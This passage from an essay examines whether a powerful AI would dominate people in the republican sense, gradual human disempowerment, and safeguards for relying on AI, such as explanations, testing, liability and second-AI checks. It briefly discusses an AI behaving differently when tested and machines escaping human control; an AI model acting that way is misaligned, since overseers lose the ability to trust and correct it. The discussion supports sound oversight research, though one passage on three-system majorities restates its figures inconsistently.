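Sparrow concludes that people should not want such a system to exist, however friendly it is. This conclusion also requires the premise that nothing the system offers is worth the loss of freedom.

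Pettit uses "important choices" to mean basic liberties such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's own affairs, so a satnav that could send a driver the wrong way doesn't make her unfree. The second premise also isn't true of present chatbots, because their makers can switch them off. Sparrow has no firm view on whether superintelligence will arrive, and argues only about what it would mean if it did.

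### The kind slave-owner

Republicans usually defend the first premise with the example of a slave-owner who leaves his slaves alone. If freedom were only the absence of interference, his slaves would be fairly free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds that, on that view, a slave who learned to humour his owner would become freer as he got better at it, which seems absurd. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

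The example of the kind slave-owner is powerful, but slavery involves wrongs besides the owner's power to interfere. The owner takes the slaves' labour and can sell them, and the law treats them as inferior. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks this inferiority is the main wrong. As Pettit describes his view, only a human being can subordinate another, so a machine could not. If Kolodny is right, the example is less relevant to machines than Sparrow supposes. Kolodny accepts, though, that people may have other reasons to object to an alien power over them.

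Pettit and Kolodny also disagree about whether a person can be dominated or subordinated without noticing. Kolodny thinks subordination exists only if it registers with the people involved, for example when the weaker one submits. Pettit thinks a person can be dominated without ever finding out. On his view, people's contentment under a powerful machine would not show that they were free.

### The patient under anaesthetic

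A patient under general anaesthetic is more helpless than most slaves, because the surgeon could do almost anything to her, but few people would say that she has a master. She chose the operation and agreed to its limits, other staff are watching, and she can complain or sue when she wakes up.

In a similar example from Pettit, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to return it early, he interferes with her choices, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

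An unconscious patient who arrives by ambulance has given the surgeon no instructions. Some republican theorists think that effective, publicly known rules are enough to control the surgeon's power over her. Others think the people affected should have that control themselves, but this patient has it only as a citizen who shares in making the rules.

Now suppose that the surgeon answers to nobody, that no one else in the hospital can follow what he is doing, and that the patient will never be well enough to leave. He is now much more like the slave-owner, though he is as skilful and kind as before. People can therefore be helpless for a time and still be free, as long as someone can hold the stronger party to account. Whether a powerful AI system is like the ordinary surgeon depends on whether anyone can still hold it to account.

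### Interference that has to serve people's interests

One reply to Sparrow is that a friendly machine would interfere only in people's interests. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit wrote that power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Sparrow answers that a friendly machine would serve people because it wanted to, as a benevolent dictator might. A democratic government has to listen to its citizens, because they can contest its decisions and in the end overthrow it.

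Designers might build a system that could never want to act against people. Sparrow doubts that anything with such limits would be a real agent. Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God* that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Sparrow's other worry is harder to answer. If designers make the system's motives permanent and get people's interests slightly wrong, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

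This reply therefore assumes that people can impose a constraint that holds against a system cleverer than they are, and can still revise what the system treats as their interests. The constraint need not be perfect. Pettit asks for enough security that people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and he accepts that social pressure can supply some of it. A rich man may leave his neighbours alone because they would otherwise shun him, but it is hard to see why the threat of being shunned would restrain a machine.

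The republican standard may also be too high for any society to meet. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. If so, some domination is unavoidable, and the practical question is how much people have to put up with. A government that can lose an election would still dominate people less than a machine that nobody can switch off.

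### A machine without a will

Another reply is that machines can't dominate anyone, because domination requires an agent with a will, which automated systems lack. Sparks and Jayaram argue this in *Rule by Automation* (2022), and they even think automation could make people freer. A police officer who is allowed to search anyone he reasonably suspects has a good deal of discretion, so people may feel they have to stay on his good side. Drivers don't have to do that with a speed camera, because it has no such discretion.

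Sparks and Jayaram accept that a machine can carry out its owner's will. If a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan, and customers can't contest the decision, the bankers still have power over them. Automation reduces domination only if the public controls the system, people can challenge its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone could accept as relevant. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that social media companies already fail this kind of test, because they can influence what users think and do while users have few ways to hold them to account. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas extends this criticism to less conspicuous AI systems on which people's basic liberties increasingly depend.

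The reply works only if the system has no will of its own. A speed camera has none, but this is less obvious for an AI agent that works towards a goal for days and chooses its own steps. Pettit also thinks a dominator must be aware of its power, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems are aware of anything.

Some philosophers think domination doesn't require an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Václav Havel's example of a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia who displays a political slogan he doesn't believe in because everyone is expected to, including the officials who would punish him for refusing. If such a system can dominate people, so could a network of AI systems, even if none of them wanted anything.

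### Freedom and lives saved

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this would always be bad. He imagines a future in which humans grow decadent and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort, and he thinks it would be better if their AI system could stop them. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to step in for the right reasons. He also notes that Sparrow's argument would count equally against a perfectly good God, so anyone who would be glad for God to exist has to reject one of the argument's premises.

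Believers may answer that God could not turn out to be badly designed. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI system would be the right kind of agent to have such power. His reply assumes that people could recognise such an agent before handing over control, because afterwards it would be too late.

It also assumes that the benefits depend on giving the machine unchecked power. Suppose an AI system would save 10,000 lives a year if nobody could overrule it, and 9,500 if people could appeal against its decisions and switch it off. Removing these checks would then save 500 lives a year, not 10,000. If removing them also created a 1% chance each year of a disaster they would have prevented, then, counting only lives, they would be worth keeping if the disaster would kill more than 500 ÷ 0.01 = 50,000 people. Anyone who also values freedom should keep them even if the disaster would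 kill somewhat fewer.

### Dependence is already normal

People constantly depend on others who know more than they do. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how long certain subatomic particles last. No single author could have done all the work or vouched for every part of it. Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe something because experts have good reasons for it, even if that person couldn't understand those reasons. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would have less reliable beliefs.

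In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier, like Mayer and colleagues, described trust as accepting vulnerability to someone else. She complained that philosophers had written mostly about agreements between equals, although everyone starts life as an infant who depends completely on someone else. She thought trust usually involves giving the other person some discretion, which they can abuse even with good intentions. For example, a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it improves the room has betrayed the parents' trust.

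Baier thought a trusting relationship was morally sound only if it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on. A marriage would fail this test if the husband relied on his wife having nowhere else to go. So would an AI company's relationship with its customers if the company relied on them not realising how hard it would be to leave.

Hardwig and Baier together make it difficult to object to dependence as such. Someone who accepts a surgeon's judgement without understanding it can't reject an AI system's judgement merely because she doesn't understand it. But dependence on human experts comes with protections that dependence on a much more capable machine might lack.

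People have some protection when those they depend on share their risks. An airline pilot will die too if the plane crashes, and legislators have to live under their own laws. An AI system that allows a factory to pollute the air does not have to breathe it. This protection is often weak among people as well, since generals rarely die in the attacks they order.

Rival experts provide a better one. A patient who doubts her doctor can ask another, and Hardwig's physicists could catch one another's mistakes. If a machine surpassed every human expert, only another machine could give a useful second opinion, and it might make the same mistakes. This matters less where answers are easy to verify. Software can check a mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it, but it can't check a prison sentence that way.

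People can also usually stop relying on an expert. A passenger who dislikes driverless taxis can take the bus. But if a country closed its medical schools because AI had replaced doctors, it would need more than a decade to train new specialists. For now, people can choose between several AI companies and still turn to human experts, so most dependence on AI is closer to the kind Hardwig describes than to the kind Sparrow describes.

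### Parents, doctors, states and pets

Writers on AI have compared people's future relationship with powerful machines to several familiar relationships, which differ in how well the weaker party can protect itself.

| Relationship | Who can leave? | Who can object? | Whose interests set the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child and parent | The child, after growing up | The child, with help from relatives or the authorities | The child's, as the parent sees them |
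| Patient and doctor | Usually either | The patient, who can refuse treatment or complain | The patient's, within medical rules |
| Citizen and state | The citizen, if another country will accept them | Citizens, through courts, protests and elections | The citizens', if those checks work |
| Pet and owner | The owner, who can give the pet away | Other people, if the owner is cruel | The owner's |
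| Equal partners | Either | Either | Both parties' |

The parent is the most appealing model of a stronger party that means well. Jorion's *Why I wrote Rethinking Intelligence in the Age of Artificial Minds* repeats a remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that the only clear precedent for controlling something more intelligent is a baby's power over its mother. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents unavoidably dominate their children but should do so as little as they can. This domination is tolerable largely because children need care and eventually grow up, but people might never catch up with a machine that improved faster than they did.

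In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of intelligent machines, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later said people would want to be the family pet and be taken care of. Sparrow thinks even a well-loved pet is free to roam the house only because its owner allows it. In *Domination Versus Domestication* (2015), Klein instead hopes people can domesticate AI as they did wolves. He complained that a driver couldn't ask a satnav whether it was sure about a turn. Chatbots can now answer that question, but Klein also wanted a collaborator to be benevolent, admit mistakes and share people's values.

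Jorion proposes a covenant in which humans and machines would have lasting reasons to cooperate despite their unequal power. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) calls for "conditional mutualism", in which both sides benefit and people can still contest and reverse what AI systems do. In computer simulations, this arrangement was stable and led to almost no domination. But the model assumes that humans and AI each supply something the other needs, which may not remain true. If AI no longer needed anything from people, it would have little reason to bargain with them, as research on power and dependence between people would predict.

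A patient's relationship with a doctor is a reasonable model for asking a chatbot for advice, because the user can ignore the advice or ask someone else. For a system that nobody can avoid, a citizen's relationship with the state is a better model, because citizens have ways to object even when they can't leave. It is also the most demanding model, since it requires courts, elections or something similar that can overrule the machine.

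### When institutions no longer need people

States listen to their citizens partly because the law requires it and partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end that need, and that people could then lose control of their institutions without any machine seizing power.

The process might start with companies replacing workers because AI is cheaper. Each decision could make sense for the company, but together they would leave most people with little economic influence. Governments would get more of their revenue from automated businesses and less from taxing wages, and could use AI for administration and policing, so a general strike would no longer frighten them. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, which could make them more willing to hand over further decisions.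 Each change would make the others easier. Kulveit and colleagues think making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, because competition would still push companies and states to rely on people less. They fear the loss of influence could become permanent and even end in human extinction.

Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because their governments can raise money without taxing most citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway has remained a democracy, though it already was one when it found oil. Even oil states need people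 to run hospitals and serve in the army, so these cases can't show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) replies that people could lose their wages without losing their wealth. Humans would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. As consumers, people would still decide which films and ideas succeeded. Davidson expects power to concentrate among a small number of owners and officials, but he finds it hard to see how those few would also lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He thinks their losing control this way is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

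This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it offers most people little comfort. A person who owns no shares would depend on taxes that others chose to pay. Even people with savings would need the state to protect their property, and they couldn't fall back on a job if the state stopped doing so. For them, being dominated by a few humans with obedient machines might be no better than being dominated by the machines.

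Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. If so, *Gradual Disempowerment* is wrong to treat every loss of human control as a harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions, and that this becomes permanent disempowerment only if they lose all realistic means of regaining their influence. For example, a city that lets AI run its buses still controls them if it can change the timetable or hire drivers.

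*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation run by AI, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. But people can keep formal power after losing real influence. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends them. This example doesn't show that power can slip away unnoticed, because Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded.

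Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects similar resistance to AI. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing changes that reinforce one another while leaving out the strikes, protests and political movements that could slow or reverse them. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before it arrives. Americans' gloomy view of AI makes it plausible that many would resist.

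Davidson likewise thinks people could respond to a gradual loss of power as it happened, when they would understand it better. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would lose their bargaining power as the problem became clearer. Workers can win a strike while their employer still needs them. If they wait until AI can do all their jobs, refusing to work would put no pressure on the employer, even if many of them were angry enough to strike.

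## What makes it safer and easier to live with more capable systems?

While employers and governments still need people, people can insist on safeguards, so it matters which ones work. Some safeguards are meant to make people more willing to rely on a good system, and others to make them less willing to rely on a bad one. Inspections, courts and similar institutions are meant to hold the people who build and run a system accountable for what it does.

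These aims can conflict. Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to use a diagnostic system that outperforms them, so it has the system explain its answers in clear, confident prose. If this makes the doctors accept more of its answers, whether right or wrong, patients benefit while the system is good but suffer if a later version is worse. A design serves both aims only if it leads people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and few designs have done that.

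### A little control

One well-tested way to get people to use a good algorithm is to let them change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict how high-school students had ranked in a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could rely on their own predictions or use a statistical model's, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions and 68% chose it when they could adjust them by up to 2 percentiles. People who could adjust the model's predictions were also more accurate, because more of them used the model.

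Moving a prediction by 2 percentiles makes almost no difference when the typical error is 17.5, so people were responding more to the feeling of control than to its effects. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model also thought it was more accurate, although it was the same model. The seller of a bad system could exploit this. In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use an ordinary earlier participant's forecasts if they could modify them, so allowing changes seems to increase reliance on any adviser, good or bad.

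Giving people more control over AI decisions has mixed results. Irlenbusch describes research on teacher recruitment in Ghana in which an AI system did better alone than when it assisted human assessors, who ignored its recommendations and went back to their own ways of grading. But people improved loan decisions when they had plenty of information and could question the system's advice. Limiting people to small adjustments is sensible when the algorithm is known to be better, but they need the power to reject its answer altogether when nobody knows that.

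### Why people put up with errors

People also value what a machine lets them do in the rest of their lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore through video diaries and long interviews. The users most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. One businesswoman's chatbot said it would make her a presentation for investors, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she also credited it with helping her escape a religious cult. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a figure in its investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

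In the earlier forecasting experiments, by contrast, many people were put off using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The participants were choosing between two ways of doing a task they could do themselves. Chatbot users often get help they would otherwise go without, which may be why they forgive so much. If so, people accept help from AI because it makes them feel capable, not because they have judged it reliable. Warning them that it makes mistakes would change little, since many already know.

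Beacock and colleagues found that people with unpredictable lives and little support perceived the largest gains from chatbots and also used them for more sensitive matters. People who doubted their own judgement tended to defer to chatbots more. Those with the most to gain may therefore also be the most exposed to bad advice.

The research shows that people felt more capable, but it can't show that chatbots made them so. Because it covered daily users, it would have missed anyone who had quit after an error. Google paid for it and employed several of the researchers. But many participants feared becoming dependent, and few felt they had any more influence over employers, governments or AI itself. For example, a chatbot can help someone apply for a job without giving her any say over how the employer's software ranks her application.

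### Explanations and sources

Everett and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether explanations, a popular remedy for distrust, increase trust at all. It matters more whether they help people notice errors. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The table shows how often they agreed with it.

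| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation undid most of that reduction.

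It may still be worth giving people both explanations and sources. If they behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, adding explanations to the sources would lead them to accept about 62 more right answers and about four more wrong ones out of every 1,000 answers. That would be a net benefit unless accepting a wrong answer is more than about 14 times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be with a drug dose.

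Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When the system was wrong, people who opened one got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who check sources may already be more careful. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, agreeing with 70% of such answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Better models will probably contradict themselves less, which would remove one of the few clues a layperson can use.

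Explanations might do less harm if they included arguments against the answer as well as for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and maths exam problems that were too hard for them to check, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. People accepted about 58% of the wrong answers when they saw an argument for the answer, 53% when they saw no explanation, and 47% when they saw arguments on both sides. But each group had only 25 people, so differences of this size could easily be chance. People who saw the model's full written reasoning judged as accurately overall (60%) as those who saw both sides.

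Other research also suggests that people use explanations badly. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that interfaces with explanations improved people's understanding of a system but made them rely on it too much.

### Thinking before looking

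People who see a machine's answer first tend to stay close to it. A designer can require them to answer first, or otherwise make it harder to simply accept the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people, who had to identify the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate to a meal. Some gave their own answer before seeing the AI system's, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Together, these groups followed 48% of the system's wrong suggestions, compared with 64% among people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

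However, the obstacles barely changed overall accuracy (57% against 56%), so people must also have rejected some correct suggestions, which cancelled most of the gain. The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy thinking hard, who probably needed it least. Participants found these designs more complex but didn't like or trust them significantly less, though designers often worry that such obstacles annoy people.

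Tests with language models have been no more encouraging. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people attempted logic problems and estimated quantities in pictures, then saw a model's advice and answered again. Some of the advice carried a disclaimer, some had its uncertain parts highlighted, and some only hinted at the answer. These changes made people rely less on bad advice, but generally didn't make them better at following good advice while rejecting bad advice.

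In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks, most of which contained a planted mistake. Some first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. None of these groups missed significantly fewer mistakes than people who answered no questions. Participants rated the combination most helpful, so their ratings didn't reflect how well it helped them catch mistakes.

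Obstacles may also lose their effect over time. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions doctors who see so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them, and cites evidence that obstacles can make people defer to a machine more. A hospital would do better to save obstacles for the few decisions where an error would be serious and the doctor could recognise it.

### Showing how sure the machine is

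A system could state how likely it is to be right. If its confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence will be correct. That would help people decide which answers to check, but it wouldn't show them which 20% are wrong. Someone who knows nothing about tax treaties and has no better source should accept all of these answers, including the wrong ones, while a tax lawyer who would be right 90% of the time should trust her own judgement instead. The figure therefore improves a decision only when someone has an alternative and knows roughly how good it is.

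This may explain why, in earlier research cited by Palod and colleagues, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to a system's accuracy without improving their decisions. In *To Trust or to Think*, adding a confidence figure when the system was unsure made no significant difference. The stated confidence of language models is also often too high, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is harder to calculate reliably than for older systems.

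Confidence scores could instead determine which questions go to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI system was unsure. The system had got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the system's top two answers helped them on the 46 but not on the 76. The researchers didn't find the same imbalance when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the system's answers. People may therefore be better at catching a system's mistakes when they can't see its answers.

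### Experts whom nobody can check

None of these designs makes a layperson a good judge of a much more capable system. People have the same difficulty with surgeons and structural engineers, and few try to judge them personally. An examining board has tested the surgeon, the hospital keeps records of her results, and another surgeon can give a second opinion. If something goes wrong, investigators can look for the cause and a court can award damages. Patients have to trust that these institutions work, but they don't need to understand surgery.

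Commercial aviation relies on such institutions more than almost any other industry. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide in 2018–2022, compared with one for every 350,000 in 1968–1977. Better engines and navigation explain some of the improvement, but the industry also learned from its accidents in a way few others do.

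After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators put the body of another Comet in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal cracked. Investigators in most countries now work separately from the courts, because people speak more freely when the aim is to prevent the next accident. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA.

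The table compares aviation's safeguards with the nearest equivalents for AI.

| Safeguard | In aviation | Nearest equivalent for AI | If nobody can follow the system's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Exams and repeated simulator checks for pilots | Tests before release and after each update | Covers only situations like those in the tests |
| Audit | Inspection of designs, factories and maintenance | Inspection of training, testing and security | Covers the company's conduct, but not the reasons for a decision |
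| Second opinion | A second pilot | A human expert or another AI system | Depends on whether the second adviser can really judge |
| Liability | Airlines compensate victims' families | Companies pay for harm their systems cause | Still works if victims can show that the system harmed them |
| Incident investigation | Flight recorders and wreckage | Saved records and repeated trials | Can show when a system fails, but not always why |
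| Right of appeal | Pilots can challenge the loss of a licence | People can challenge a machine's decision | Can correct wrong facts, but not easily a wrong judgement |

### Testing a system that nobody understands

Passing a test is weaker evidence of ability for an AI system than for a pilot. An examiner who sees a pilot handle one engine failure well can reasonably expect him to handle a slightly different one, because people's abilities tend to go together. AI systems can be brilliant at one task and poor at a similar one. A company can also replace a model overnight, and the old test results may not apply to the new one.

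When inspectors can't follow how a system works, they have to rely mainly on counting its failures, and rare failures take a great many tests to rule out. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, inspectors can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

3 ÷ *n*

Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Aircraft makers avoid this much testing for conventional flight software by tracing the code back to written requirements, which inspectors can read. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, not from rules that someone wrote. Models often print their reasoning, but Palod and colleagues cite evidence that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

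A system may also behave differently during tests. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The worry is that an AI system might do something similar without anyone planning it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

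Inspectors can repeat a test on an AI model without it remembering earlier attempts, an advantage they don't have with a human pilot. For example, they can give a model the same job application a thousand times and change only the applicant's name. If its decision changes, they have found discrimination without understanding the model. This kind of test only finds faults that somebody has thought to look for.

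### Who answers for mistakes

Of all the safeguards, liability depends least on understanding how an AI system works. Under an international treaty, airlines must compensate the families of passengers who die in accidents, up to a fixed limit, even if nobody proves the airline was careless. A similar rule for AI would give companies a reason to find faults that inspectors had missed. But liability works badly when harm is hard to trace, as with a thousand slightly worse hiring decisions, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

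Lawmakers would also have to decide in advance who is liable for harm, because people can use a machine to avoid blame. Irlenbusch describes an experiment in which people punished someone less for a bad outcome if that person had delegated the task to a machine, but not if the person had delegated it to a human. In another experiment, which involved real charitable donations, people handed moral choices to AI more readily than to another person. But if users bear all the liability, experienced workers may reject good advice because they expect to be blamed for a system they don't control.

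An appeal needs someone who can tell whether the decision was wrong. British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters after faulty accounting software called Horizon made it look as if money was missing from their branches. The courts presumed that the computer was working properly, and the sub-postmasters couldn't get the records that would have shown otherwise. Because Horizon was ordinary software, experts could work out its faults once they had access. If an AI system refuses someone parole based on a pattern no human can follow, the appeal judge may only be able to check that it had the right facts. For such decisions, a court could require a system whose reasons people can inspect, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

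Aviation also shows the risk of a regulator depending on the company it inspects. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software responded to a faulty sensor reading by forcing their noses down. The American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing. Flight recorder data soon pointed to the software, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. An AI regulator without its own experts and test equipment would depend on companies even more, because often only the makers of the best models can examine them.

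### A second AI system as the check

If only a machine can judge another machine's work, a second AI system seems like the natural choice to check the first. It can read everything, its attention doesn't lapse after 1,000 correct answers, and it costs little. How much it helps depends on whether its mistakes differ from those of the first system.

Suppose three systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with a probability of

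0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

Suppose three AI systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. When all three agree, they are right about 93% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. A user who sees them agree can't tell from that alone which case she is in.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use such panels. They had 348 people predict things such as a stranger's income, with advice from one, three or five simple AI models that were each 70% accurate. People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter eased the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused. Someone who consults several systems should therefore pay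 most attention to objections, and a product that merges the answers into one confident reply would hide them.

Current language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Irlenbusch also describes research in which language models ranking CVs favoured those written in their own style, so a model may overrate work that resembles its own.

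A second system is a much weaker check on the first if the two share errors. If the first system is wrong in 2% of cases and the second catches 90% of its errors, only 0.2% get through. But if the second system shares half of those errors, 1.1% get through, more than five times as many. Human second opinions can lose their independence in the same way, for example when two doctors consult the same AI system. Irlenbusch cites an experiment in which advice from AI made individuals more accurate but their judgements more alike, so the group gained less from combining them.

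The best evidence for a safeguard comes from systems that argue with each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models defend opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judge hadn't read. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people who had neither the debate nor the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real, so judges had some evidence they could trust. It is less clear how well debate would work on questions with no text to quote.

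A second AI system is therefore most useful when it finds something that people or simple software can verify, such as a missing citation, a test that a program fails or a gap in a proof. The woman with the flat abroad could ask a rival company's chatbot to quote the treaty article the first one relied on, then look up the article on a government website. She might not understand every clause, but she would at least know that the article exists and covers property. She would learn much less if she only asked the second chatbot whether the first was right and it said yes.
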